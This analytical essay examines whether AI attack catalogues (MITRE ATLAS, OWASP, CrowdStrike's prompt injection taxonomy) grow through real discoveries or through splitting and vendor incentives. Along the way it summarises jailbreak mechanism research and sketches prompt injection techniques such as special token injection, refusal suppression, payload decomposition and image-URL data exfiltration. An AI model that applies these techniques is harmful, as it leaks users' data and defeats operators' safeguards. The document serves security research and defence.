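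The benchmark figures also depend heavily on one source. ASB, a benchmark for AI agents, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. A count of templates includes these as 2,000 attacks, although they contain only five constructions.

The benchmark templates are labeled with 33 of the 34 techniques, in 631 different combinations. Someone compiling a list from this collection could inflate it from 33 entries to 631 by listing combinations instead of techniques, without adding any attack texts.

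Some of those 631 sets are probably labelling errors. Damianakis, the first author, labelled 300 templates by hand without seeing the model's answers. Damianakis and the model chose exactly the same classes for 87% of them, but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. No one else labelled the sample, so these figures measure agreement with one of the taxonomy's creators, and an independent reader might label the templates differently.

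### What PIAtlas leaves out

Damianakis and Psounis found no category in the 44 earlier schemes that required a seventh class, though they treat the six classes as provisional and have rules for adding more. This is good evidence that published injections use a small number of rhetorical and structural devices. But the evidence is not fully independent, because the same two people designed the classes, decided what fitted them and set aside nearly half of the categories as describing something other than how an injection is constructed.

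The taxonomy also excludes delivery, goal and search method by design. If an attacker finds a way to plant text in an agent's long-term memory, PIAtlas treats it as a new channel for a familiar construction. The taxonomy therefore can't identify new delivery methods, although attackers put much of their ingenuity into delivery. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026. All of them used instruction manipulation and none used more than three classes, but in many the decisive factor was how the text reached the model or stayed hidden from people. Their results therefore support the recombination claim for the construction of injections, but not for whole attacks.

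### Do attacks with the same label look alike?

Damianakis and Psounis also tested whether a program could recover their categories without seeing the labels. They converted each benchmark template into a vector with a text encoder instructed to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore the topic. They then sorted the vectors into 33 clusters and compared these with the 631 sets of techniques. Their main measure was adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groupings.

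The clusters scored 0.51, well above chance, but sorting the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. Without the repetitive ASB templates, the scores fell to 0.37 for the clusters and 0.32 for sorting by benchmark. The encoder therefore recovered only a little more of the taxonomy than the templates' sources alone would reveal.

The researchers also made a map with ten clusters, and comparing pairs of templates on it gives a more damaging result. Two templates with identical techniques shared a cluster 98% of the time if they came from the same benchmark, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones. Two templates chosen at random shared a cluster 15% of the time.

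Damianakis and Psounis blame the encoder, which still responds to each benchmark's style of writing. They point out that two runs of the labelling model agreed closely, which shows that the labels are repeatable, but a model can apply a distinction consistently even if the distinction makes no difference to how an attack works. A few large groups may also dominate the pair counts. One cluster holds 800 ASB templates and another holds 738 from two other benchmarks, with the same leading techniques in both clusters. The result doesn't support the idea that identically built attacks from different sources form a natural group, though it doesn't refute the taxonomy either.

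### Do different jailbreaks exploit different features?

Descriptions, labels and text encoders all leave out the model under attack. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) studied the model's internal activity in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. For each model they trained probes, small classifiers that use its internal activity at the end of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed.

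On familiar methods, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five models and over 80% accurate for three. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained new probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy on the omitted method was 41% to 64% for four of the models, depending on the type of probe. It was 74% to 79% for the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit distinct internal features.

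This is evidence against treating all jailbreaks as one attack, but it has another possible explanation. Some methods succeed far more often than others. On the Mistral model, the median method worked 26% of the time and the best over 90%. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting which method was in use and applying the success rate it had learned for that method. Such a probe would fail on an unfamiliar method even if that method exploited the same weakness as the familiar ones. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes couldn't detect.

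They also used the probes to change the models' internal activity. On harmful requests with no jailbreak, the most effective type of probe could raise average compliance from 21% to 41% or lower it to 5%, so the probes capture something that affects whether a model complies. But this experiment didn't compare jailbreak methods, so it isn't evidence that they differ.

An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined 25 types of jailbreak on four models. For each type that worked well, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference in internal activity between requests with the jailbreak and the same requests without it. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's activity while it answered jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

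Subtracting a vector derived from one type of jailbreak stopped most jailbreaks of other types. On average, 0% to 14% of the previously successful attacks still worked, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% when the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same size. The vector for GCG, whose suffixes look like gibberish, stopped every test attack on the three models where the researchers tried it. Ball and colleagues suggest that different jailbreaks may share an internal mechanism.

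Both findings can hold if jailbreaks prevent refusal in different ways. One might make a request look harmless, while another makes a refusal seem out of place. Subtracting either vector could restore the refusal even if the jailbreaks had nothing else in common, much as one drug can bring down fevers caused by different infections. Ball and colleagues looked for a common mechanism and found only partial evidence of one. Effective jailbreaks usually reduced the model's internal signal that a request was harmful, but the size of the reduction had no clear relationship with success.

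The choice of models may also matter, because jailbreaks may look more alike inside models with little safety training. Many jailbreaks worked easily on the models that Ball and colleagues used, and the probes of Kirch and colleagues transferred best on the model with no explicit safety training.

Kirch and colleagues' findings conflict even less with the claim that new attacks reuse old parts, because the study compared methods with one another, not later attacks with earlier ones. Attackers could build most new attacks from a few hundred primitives even if those primitives exploit many different weaknesses.

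A researcher could test whether a composite attack adds anything by training a defence on each of its primitives separately and then trying it on the combination. If the defence stopped the combination, the existing entries would probably be enough. If it stopped each primitive alone but repeatedly failed on the combination, there would be a much stronger case for giving the composite its own entry.

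## How catalogues grow from version to version

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue went from 66 techniques to 84 in late 2025, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. Some of the growth comes from new attacks, or at least new targets, but MITRE has also split old entries and moved others between levels. Its release notes rarely give enough detail to separate these changes. The guide attributes the growth to "the accelerating evolution of AI threats", and security companies often treat longer catalogues as evidence of what attackers are doing.

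### ATLAS from 2021 to 2026

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Both levels | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (data 2.0.0) | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | 47 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 140 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | about 101 | about 69 | about 170 | 57 |

The first row comes from MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), the changelog for the launch of the ATLAS website, and the second from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). The November 2025 figures come from Vectra AI's guide, which credits them to MITRE's changelog. They are probably right, but the guide contains an error elsewhere. It names Command and Control as the tactic MITRE added that month, while MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, dates that tactic to April 2024 and Lateral Movement to late October 2025.

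The May 2026 totals come from CyberDefenders, and a copy of MITRE's data file for that release also has 101 techniques. The "170 techniques" that EC-Council reports must therefore include both techniques and sub-techniques. This mistake is easy to make because the July file keeps both in one list and gives every item the type "technique". The combined count for ATLAS grew by about a fifth between November 2025 and May 2026.

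ATLAS grew by about 1.3 entries a month from June 2021 to September 2025, counting both levels, and by about seven a month from then until May 2026. MITRE's update page lists 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, or one every three months, and Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. More frequent releases add attacks to the catalogue sooner without increasing the number of attacks that exist, so some of the growth in early 2026 may be additions that MITRE would otherwise have made later in the year.

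The case studies are some evidence against padding. Between June 2021 and May 2026, entries at both levels grew 3.6-fold, while case studies, which record incidents and demonstrations, grew 4.4-fold. If MITRE had mostly been splitting old attacks more finely, entries should have grown faster than case studies.

This is reassuring, but MITRE also chooses which case studies to write up, and the two totals aren't independent. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, helped write the case study SesameOp, about a backdoor that received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API. The same case inspired a new technique, AI Service API, so a single event raised both totals.

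### Fifteen additions in one release

Version 5.0.0 is a good release to examine because MITRE lists all fifteen additions by name. Eight are sub-techniques, and MITRE developed the agent-related additions with Zenity. The table sorts the additions under the headings of the accounting identity. The last column compares them mainly with older entries as worded in the July 2026 file. MITRE may have reworded those entries since version 5.0.0.

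| Addition | Entries | Most likely heading | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning, with Memory and Thread | 3 | scope expansion | the prompt injection entry already covers effects that last through a session |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration, with Embedded Knowledge, Tool Definitions and Activation Triggers | 4 | scope expansion | Discover AI Artifacts already covered searches for a victim's AI software |
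| Modify AI Agent Configuration | 1 | scope expansion | ATLAS already covered LLMs with plugins |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | 1 | scope expansion | stealing passwords from files is an old attack on ordinary computers |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | 1 | scope expansion or discovery | depends on whether document-retrieval systems were already in scope |
| Data from AI Services, with RAG Databases and AI Agent Tools | 3 | scope expansion or split | Data from Information Repositories already covered shared stores of documents |
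| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | 1 | split | sending data out may differ enough from other misuse of tools |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered | 1 | split | MITRE applies it only to agents, a newer target |

(RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is a set-up in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question.)

On this sorting, nine entries look like scope expansion, two look like splits and four could be either. MITRE doesn't mark any of the fifteen as a promotion or as an import from ATT&CK. It has acknowledged imports before, but only in general terms. In the June 2021 notes, it credited ATT&CK with 14 of the 16 tactics and "several techniques" without naming them.

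The hardest decision is whether to classify an addition as discovery or scope expansion. ATLAS has always covered AI systems in general, and an agent is an AI system, so one could argue that agents were in scope from the start and MITRE had failed to describe attacks on them. Most of the fifteen additions would then count as discoveries. The identity can't settle this without a stated boundary for the old version, which the changelog doesn't give.

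The release also renames LLM Plugin Compromise as AI Agent Tool Invocation. This doesn't change the total, but it probably widens the entry. MITRE dates the entry to October 2023, so ATLAS already covered LLMs connected to other software two years before the agent release. That weakens the case for treating everything about agents as new.

Three of the fifteen entries, Context Poisoning, Discover AI Agent Configuration and Data from AI Services, are parent techniques that were added together with their sub-techniques. If each parent covers only what its sub-techniques describe, the fifteen entries contain at most twelve attacks.

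Six of the fifteen also concern one target, the agent's configuration. They cover finding it, reading three parts of it, taking passwords from it and changing it. ATLAS sorts techniques by the attacker's purpose, so one new target can produce separate entries under Discovery, Credential Access and Persistence. A catalogue sorted by target might have needed only one entry.

### How much evidence stands behind an entry

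Version 5.0.0 introduced maturity labels for techniques. A *feasible* technique has worked only in research. The next grade, *demonstrated*, means the technique has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system. The highest grade, *realized*, means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The July 2026 file has 95 entries numbered from AML.T0000 to AML.T0053, which are mostly the older techniques and their sub-techniques.

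| Level | Realized | Demonstrated | Feasible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 25 | 13 | 3 | 41 |
| Sub-techniques | 20 | 23 | 11 | 54 |
| Both | 45 | 36 | 14 | 95 |

Nearly half of these entries have been used in real attacks, and only about one in seven is supported by research alone. The share used in real attacks could be lower among higher-numbered techniques, since attackers have had less time to use them. Techniques score better than sub-techniques partly because they cover more. Every parent in this range has a label at least as high as those of its sub-techniques, so splitting an entry tends to produce a parent with strong evidence and some sub-techniques with little.

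Some of the realized entries aren't specific to AI. Twelve of the 45 have a counterpart in ATT&CK, including phishing and the use of stolen accounts. Another is Consumer Hardware, which covers attackers who buy a computer. Attackers do all of these things, but buying a computer is little evidence of variety in attacks on AI.

The labels can also be wrong. MITRE added Deepfake-Assisted Phishing in April 2026 and labelled it only "feasible", although its description mentions extensive campaigns that have cost companies significant sums. Perhaps nobody has yet linked the entry to a case study. Even when the labels are right, maturity measures whether an attack works, and two realized entries can still describe the same attack.

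### Splits inside the older entries

Cost Harvesting, which means running up a victim's bill for AI services, has been in ATLAS since 2021. In March 2026 it gained three sub-techniques: Excessive Queries (many cheap requests), Resource-Intensive Queries (a few expensive ones) and Agentic Resource Consumption (tricking an agent into wasteful work).

The first two are splits. MITRE cites *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 paper, as a source for Resource-Intensive Queries, so the method is older than the ATLAS website. Another 2021 entry, Denial of AI Service, describes both floods of requests and inputs that demand heavy computation, although there the attacker's aim is to degrade the service. The agent version is more plausibly new. All three have the label "feasible", so the catalogue gained three entries with no known incidents behind them.

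MITRE doesn't always split a technique when it could. Its ATLAS entry for LLM Jailbreak describes nine common strategies, including role play, fictional settings and gradual escalation over several turns. Making each a sub-technique would add nine entries to the catalogue, and that would be hard to object to by the standard MITRE applied to Cost Harvesting. This inconsistency is a good reason not to compare the number of entries in different parts of the catalogue.

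When a catalogue turns a technique into a sub-technique, the number of techniques falls but the combined total of techniques and sub-techniques stays the same. This most likely happened to AI Intellectual Property Theft, which is older than its parent technique. It is dated May 2021, while the parent, External Harms, is dated October 2022.

The dates aren't reliable enough to rebuild the catalogue's whole history. Of the 95 entries, 59 are dated 13 May 2021, yet the changelog from the following month gives a total of only 47 for all of ATLAS. Triggered, the prompt injection sub-technique, is dated 4 November 2025, after the release that announced it. The file also doesn't record which older entry, if any, a new one came from. To separate splits from discoveries across all of ATLAS, a researcher would have to compare the text of successive versions by hand.

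### Ten items in every edition

OWASP's Top 10 list for LLM applications can't grow, so it changes in other ways. Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, OWASP widened "training data poisoning" into "data and model poisoning" and turned "model denial of service" into "unbounded consumption", which also covers much of the old entry on model theft. "Overreliance" became "misinformation", and "insecure plugin design" was dropped.

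That made room for two new entries. System prompt leakage is largely a split, since it had been covered as one kind of sensitive information disclosure. The entry on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings followed the spread of RAG and is closer to scope expansion. Because two entries were added and two removed, the total doesn't show the change.

The order of OWASP's list also changes between versions. Excessive agency rose from eighth in 2023 to sixth in 2025 and third in 2026. Over the same versions, improper output handling, which OWASP called "insecure output handling" in 2023, fell from second to fifth to tenth. Ranks reflect how urgent the compilers consider each risk, so the fall doesn't mean there are fewer ways to exploit a model's output.

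A fixed length forces compilers to merge entries, but an organisation can still start another list. In December 2025 OWASP published a separate top ten for agentic applications, with entries for hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. Some of the risks are new, such as insecure communication between agents. Goal hijacking, however, often works through prompt injection, which is already first on the older list. The two lists' combined total of twenty items is a poor estimate of the number of distinct risks.

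### Restructuring with a record

ATT&CK has been through larger reorganisations than ATLAS, and MITRE has documented them better. The biggest came in 2020, when MITRE introduced sub-techniques. According to *AttackIQ Includes MITRE ATT&CK's New Sub-Techniques for Customers* (Reiber, Kennedy and Peris, 2020), the number of techniques fell from 266 to 156, and MITRE added 260 sub-techniques beneath them. The catalogue therefore shrank by 41% counting only techniques, but grew by 56% counting sub-techniques as well.

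Version 19, from April 2026, did the same thing on a smaller scale. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes a new parent technique, Social Engineering, which took in two existing techniques, Impersonation and Email Spoofing, as sub-techniques. The number of techniques therefore fell by one, while the number of entries rose by one.

A catalogue can be rearranged a good deal without its total changing. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks had 475 sub-techniques both before and after version 19. At least two were added under Social Engineering, so at least two others must have been removed. Hermes Codex, a small security site, reports that MITRE merged the old technique Impair Defenses into a new one, Disable or Modify Tools, which may explain some of the removals.

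In version 19, MITRE also split the Defense Evasion tactic, which had covered both hiding from security software and disabling it, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. SCYTHE, a security company, defends the split, arguing that combining the two made it harder for defenders to set priorities. But it notes that every report and detection rule filed under Defense Evasion now has to move to one of the two new headings.

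The split also made ATLAS's mapping to ATT&CK inaccurate. The July 2026 ATLAS file still links its Defense Evasion tactic to the ATT&CK identifier TA0005, which now belongs to Stealth alone.

Version 19 is easier to audit than an ATLAS release because it records what happened to old entries. MITRE labels an entry "revoked" when another entry replaces it and "deprecated" when MITRE retires it without a replacement. In the section on industrial control systems, MITRE revoked nine entries and named the successor of each. For instance, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials both became sub-techniques of Insecure Credentials.

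The nine entries now sit beneath five parents. If all five parents are new, the nine entries have become fourteen, or five if sub-techniques are left out. MITRE's list shows that none of these changes involved a new attack. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable changelog, and its Center for Threat-Informed Defense has a field-by-field comparison of versions 18 and 19. A researcher could use these to fill in most of the accounting identity, but would still have to judge whether an added attack was newly discovered or one that MITRE had overlooked.

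The ATT&CK notes also show growth from restored entries, which the identity has no separate term for. In October 2025 MITRE brought back Abuse Accessibility Features, a mobile technique last seen in version 6, and in October 2026 it restored another that had been missing since version 11. A restored entry adds one to the total, although it is neither a discovery nor a split. It is simplest to count it as a negative removal.

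### Do agents explain the growth?

Much of ATLAS's recent growth can be explained by the need to keep up with AI agents. An agent that can send email, run code and remember past conversations gives an attacker more targets than a chatbot that only answers questions. Cunningham and Dotter say that agents create new opportunities for adversaries because they act with less human oversight, and they list wider coverage of agents among their project's achievements.

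ATT&CK is a rough comparison for ATLAS. Its section on company networks grew 5%, from 216 techniques to 227, in the year to October 2026, while the number of ATLAS techniques grew about 53% in the eight months to May 2026. MITRE publishes both catalogues, so a general preference for longer lists can't easily explain the gap. A young catalogue of a fast-changing technology would grow faster anyway, and agents are the most obvious change in AI.

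Agents explain only part of the catalogue's recent growth, because MITRE has also been adding detail on older targets. Most of the additions in version 5.0.0 concern agents, but later additions to the older part of the catalogue are more mixed. The July 2026 file marks the kinds of system each entry applies to. In the range up to AML.T0053, it has eleven entries dated November 2025 or later, all of them sub-techniques. Five apply only to agents, three concern ordinary company systems (including the entries on malicious links and deepfake phishing), and three apply to generative or predictive AI as well as agents. This range probably understates the share of additions that concern agents, because it leaves out new techniques, which get higher numbers and may be more concerned with agents.

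Even when a target is new, the number of entries added for it depends on how the catalogue divides attacks. The spread of agent tools explains why MITRE needed to add something to ATLAS, but not why it added four entries. Suppose an attacker publishes a tool with hidden instructions, a company installs it, and the company's agent runs it. ATLAS has had separate entries for publishing a poisoned tool, compromising a supply chain through an agent's tools, getting a victim to invoke a poisoned tool, and tool poisoning itself. Defenders may find this division useful, because each stage offers a different chance to stop the attack.

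Some users want techniques divided further. Akto, another vendor, complains that ATLAS has no technique named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, and calls this "a real gap". The July file already includes poisoned MCP servers under its supply-chain entry for agent tools. A separate MCP entry would help some security teams see where their problem belongs, but it would split an existing entry and raise ATLAS's total even though nobody had found a new way to attack an agent.

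## Who gains from a higher count

A security vendor that asks for a new entry may need it for its customers, but it may also do better business when attacks look more numerous. Biologists have suspected conservationists and shell dealers of similar motives. For attack catalogues, the suspicion amounts to an argument in four parts:

1. Some people gain from listing more attacks or from presenting an attack as new.
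2. Those people decide where one attack ends and another begins.
3. Listing the same attack twice costs them little.
4. Counts therefore grow faster than the number of distinct attacks.

There is good evidence that people gain from a higher count. The drawbacks of listing duplicates and the control over boundaries between techniques vary by catalogue. The conclusion that these gains inflate counts also requires that people act on the rewards and that opposing pressures are weaker.

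### From over 150 techniques to over 220

The clearest case is a list of prompt injection methods that changed owners. Pangea, a start-up that sold safeguards for AI applications, gave away a poster called *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* and advertised it as covering over 150 methods. In September 2025 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would buy Pangea. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike snaps up Pangea to boost AI security* reported a price of about $260 million.

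In July 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions to what it called "the industry's largest taxonomy" of prompt injection techniques. It had already given totals in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), in *Introducing "AI Unlocked"* (2026), and on the download page for its own edition of the *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*. The download pages have no publication dates, so the table gives a date when each figure was online.

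| Date | Where the total appeared | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| undated | Pangea, poster | over 150 |
| 4 December 2025 | CrowdStrike, article on indirect injection | over 150 |
| 18 February 2026 | CrowdStrike, article on a training game | "hundreds" |
| 7 March 2026 | CrowdStrike, UK download page | 185+ |
| 7 July 2026 | CrowdStrike, announcement of additions | over 200 |
| 8 July 2026 | CrowdStrike, US download page | 220+ |
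| 28 July 2026 | CrowdStrike, Australian download page | 185+ |

Some of the mismatch comes from poor upkeep, since the Australian page still had the old figure three weeks after the American page had the new one. The two totals from early July are harder to explain. Both can be true, because 220 is more than 200, but they may also be counts of different things.

CrowdStrike numbers delivery methods and prompting techniques in two separate series, and the July additions include IM0018 in the first and PT0201 in the second. If neither series has gaps, the list has at least 18 + 201 = 219 entries, which is close to 220. "Over 200" could then count only the prompting techniques, or it could be the 185 from March plus the 18 additions, which makes 203. In the second case, CrowdStrike either added the 17 or so entries between 203 and 220 without announcing them or had previously left them out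 of the total. The increase from 185+ to 220+ may therefore partly reflect a change in the counting rule.

CrowdStrike's announcement describes only five of the 18 additions, and most of these resemble attacks in earlier lists:

- *Trigger-Activated Rule Addition* plants an instruction that does nothing until a certain phrase or event occurs. ATLAS had added its own sub-technique for triggered injections in September 2025.
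- *Special Token Injection* imitates the markers that separate system instructions from other text. HiddenLayer's *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, from June 2025, already included fake conversations and fake tool calls.
- *Cognitive Token Suppression* forbids the words a model would use to refuse. HiddenLayer had described this as "refusal suppression". CrowdStrike's example, however, tells the model to skip its written reasoning, which may well be a different attack.
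- *Algorithmic Payload Decomposition* cuts an instruction into pieces and tells the model how to reassemble them. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) had already reported attackers splitting instructions across several messages.
- *Unwitting User Context-Data Injection* tricks a person into bringing the malicious text into the system, for instance by pasting a note into a customer database. This is indirect injection, distinguished by who carries the text.

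None of the five looks like a wholly new mechanism, although the example about skipping reasoning comes close. They may still have filled real gaps in CrowdStrike's list, and a company can fairly call an entry new to its own catalogue. The other 13 could be more original, but companies normally highlight their most striking additions in an announcement.

CrowdStrike both decides what counts as a technique and advertises the total, so it can raise the number without anyone else's agreement. No common standard limits the count, either. In *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection*, written for the vendor Lasso Security, Saban found "surprisingly little consensus" on how to classify these attacks. Rival compilers also compete on size and detail. The newsletter Executive Offense promoted another list as "the most detailed taxonomy" of prompt injection techniques.

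It is unclear how much CrowdStrike gains from a higher count. Its July announcement ends by promoting its AI security product, so the list evidently serves as marketing. But when CrowdStrike announced the purchase of Pangea, it praised the start-up's detection rate and speed and didn't mention the 150 methods.

### Zenity's contributions to ATLAS

Zenity, the agent security company that helped MITRE write several ATLAS entries, has publicised three rounds of contributions. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* announced eight techniques and four sub-techniques. Zenity then announced 14 more entries, which match all but one of the 15 additions in ATLAS version 5.0.0. It publicised another five techniques in early 2026. If MITRE has kept all 31 entries, they make up nearly a fifth of the roughly 170 in the May 2026 release.

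The first round shows how one demonstration can produce many entries. Zenity had shown that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give a user false bank details for a payment. Zenity Labs says the details of this case helped it and MITRE develop several of the techniques. Three of them are writing text that the assistant will retrieve, putting the text in its database, and making part of the text look like a separate document. An attacker could do all three with one malicious file.

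MITRE has the final say over ATLAS, and it adapted Zenity's proposals and initially accepted only some of them. But when a company submits an attack already divided into stages, the maintainers may find it easier to accept that division than to redo it.

Zenity called one of its 2026 contributions, AI Agent Clickbait, "a new class of attack". The technique lures a web-browsing AI agent into clicking or copying something harmful. Some of Zenity's examples, such as instructions hidden in a page's code, fit the older ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection. Attacks that exploit how an agent interprets buttons and page layout are more plausibly new.

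Zenity also tells security managers that alignment with frameworks like ATLAS is becoming "a procurement signal", meaning that buyers look for it when choosing products. It suggests that organisations judge their maturity partly by the percentage of relevant ATLAS techniques their monitoring covers. Splitting techniques can change that percentage. Suppose a product detects 30 of 60 relevant techniques. If MITRE splits one of the 30 into five and the product detects all five, coverage rises from 50% to 53% (34 of 64), although the product is no better. Splitting a technique that the product misses would lower its score. A vendor therefore has a reason to want MITRE to split the techniques its own product detects.

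Zenity (2026) announced $125 million in new funding in August and cited its contributions to OWASP and ATLAS as evidence of its role in shaping standards. A Business Wire release about an industry award had made the same point in October 2025. Zenity clearly thinks the contributions help its reputation. Investors may have had other reasons to fund it, since the company also reported that its revenue had tripled in each of the past two years. Fortune (2026) described the investment as a bet that the danger in AI comes from agents acting on their own.

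Zenity has also made one of the best arguments against treating every newly reported attack as new. In *0Click Attacks*, from September 2025, it wrote that techniques "resurface, across vendors and platforms, with only small variations". Its main example is an attack that gets an AI system to display an image whose web address contains stolen data, so that loading the image sends the data to the attacker. Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against a Bing agent in June 2023. Aim Labs used it against Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025 and called it EchoLeak, and Noma Security used it against Salesforce that September and called it ForcedLeak. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison also called the Salesforce attack a "classic" of its type.

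Zenity matched ForcedLeak to seven known techniques and didn't claim a new one. This counts against the idea that vendors always exaggerate novelty. But another security company had found ForcedLeak, and Zenity pointed out that it resembled an attack Zenity had revealed a month earlier. Zenity's funding announcement describes its own AgentFlayer research as exposing "a new class" of attacks. One company's choice of words proves little, but it fits a self-interested pattern of calling one's own attacks new and treating other companies' attacks as variations.

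### Novelty in research and growth in catalogues

Researchers need publications, and a new attack is a good way to get one. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack paper can qualify as novel by applying a known technique to a new target, and every new model or interface is a new target. A defence has to keep working after attackers adapt to it, which is much harder to demonstrate. Zhang expects this imbalance to produce attacks faster than the field can consolidate its defences.

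Zhang's figures support part of this argument. Among the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security, 644 were about attacks and 518 about defences. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.1 to 1 at security conferences and journals but only 1.1 to 1 at AI ones, and several leading AI conferences had more defence papers than attack papers.

The overall ratio depends heavily on which surveys Zhang chose. Before duplicates were removed, the surveys cited 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a lead of 224. A single survey, on attacks by people who can't see inside the model, accounted for 167 of that lead. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cited 143 more defence papers than attack papers. A surplus of attack papers also doesn't show that the attacks duplicate one another. Attacks may be easier to study, as Zhang also suggests.

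Javier Rando's *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) comes closer to the problem of duplicates, arguing that most jailbreak papers look the same. It compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which research teams competed for years, and says researchers should by default avoid working on new jailbreaks. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. Colleagues replied that researchers are poor judges of their own impact and that reviewers should share the responsibility.

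Rewarding novelty can also be good policy. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) urges conference committees to accept papers on attacks against anonymised data mainly for novelty and academic interest, even when the risk looks low. Its reasons are that a harmless attack may inspire a dangerous one, and that researchers should find weaknesses before criminals do. Committees that follow this advice will accept some papers on attacks that matter little, but they will also learn of serious attacks sooner.

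Researchers usually name their own attacks, and a memorable name probably makes a paper easier to cite. Renaming an old attack seems to carry little risk, since the large literature audit found five papers that had done so without crediting the original. It is harder to tell whether researchers split their results across more papers to raise their publication counts. In the audit, novelty claims per paper fell only slightly between late 2025 and early 2026, too little to suggest that this practice is growing.

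People who maintain shared catalogues also treat additions as achievements. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter summed up a phase of work on ATLAS by listing more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 new mitigations and 20 new case studies, but gave no figures for merges or removals. They also reported other improvements, including a filter for technique maturity and a faster way to respond to incidents, so the count was not their only measure of success.

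The project also had contributors with little to gain from a longer list. The 16 contributors included security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, but also five banks and a hospital company, whose security teams have to use the list.

### Pressure to keep lists short

Duplicates do create extra work, but much of it falls on the people who use a catalogue. CrowdStrike tells security teams in *What is prompt injection?* that they will often need to map one event to several entries. Every near-duplicate gives an analyst another label to consider. If CrowdStrike's engineers use the same list to test its products, the company takes on some of the extra work too.

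The same guide reduces the whole subject to four classes: overt instructions, indirect injection, social or cognitive manipulation, and evasion. CrowdStrike recommends them to busy teams as "fast to teach and easy to triage". Pangea had used the same four in 2025. HiddenLayer groups prompts into techniques so that practitioners don't become "overwhelmed by individual prompt variations". It says its taxonomy could fit beneath the prompt injection entries in OWASP's list and ATLAS. OWASP limits its list to ten items, so its compilers have to merge entries.

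A company that sells one product for every attack doesn't need to stress how much the attacks differ, but it can still benefit from a long list, because stopping nearly all attacks is more impressive when there are more techniques. CrowdStrike, for example, claims that its product stops direct and indirect injections with "up to 99% efficacy", based on internal tests. Companies that want both a short list and a long one can arrange their entries in levels, then quote the small number to people who need training and the large number to potential buyers.

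### Why defenders want fine entries

Narrowly defined entries have practical uses apart from marketing. HiddenLayer argues that the OWASP and ATLAS categories are "not granular enough to guide prompt-level defenses". CrowdStrike suggests attaching its identifiers to test results and repair tickets, so that everyone knows which attack each result or ticket refers to. Zenity Labs argues that dividing an attack into stages lets defenders see which control they need at each stage.

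The case for splitting techniques into separate entries is strongest in testing. Suppose a filter decodes text in Base64 but not in Morse code. A tester whose checklist says only "evasion" might try Base64, see the filter work and move on. Separate entries for the two encodings make the missing test obvious, even if the attacks are otherwise almost the same.

The case for a longer list is weaker for building defences. CrowdStrike recommends one set of detection and mitigation measures for each of its four classes. For evasion, it recommends converting text to a standard form before scanning it, which applies to many kinds of disguise.

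Pangea's 2025 prompt injection contest also suggests that a few broad safeguards can stop many techniques. Players tried to get secret phrases out of a chatbot in three rooms with increasingly strong protection. In the first room, where the chatbot had only its instructions to protect it, an average of 7% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.2% in the second room, which added filters on input and output, and 0.003% in the third, which also had a prompt injection detector. The comparison isn't controlled, because the number of players fell from 806 in the first room to 108 in the second and 86 in the third. The contest also didn't allow indirect injection. Still, Pangea greatly reduced the success rate without needing a separate defence for each of its 150 methods.

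A long list of near-copies can therefore be a good checklist for testers even if it is a misleading count of threats. This means a careful tester and a marketing department might produce much the same list, so the list's length is poor evidence of its maker's motive.

### How to test whether rewards cause splitting

The rewards are well documented. CrowdStrike advertises its total number of techniques, Zenity publicises its ATLAS entries, and academics recommend accepting papers for novelty. The claim that these rewards caused anyone to split an attack is an inference. Larger research teams, the spread of AI agents and testers' needs would also lengthen the lists.

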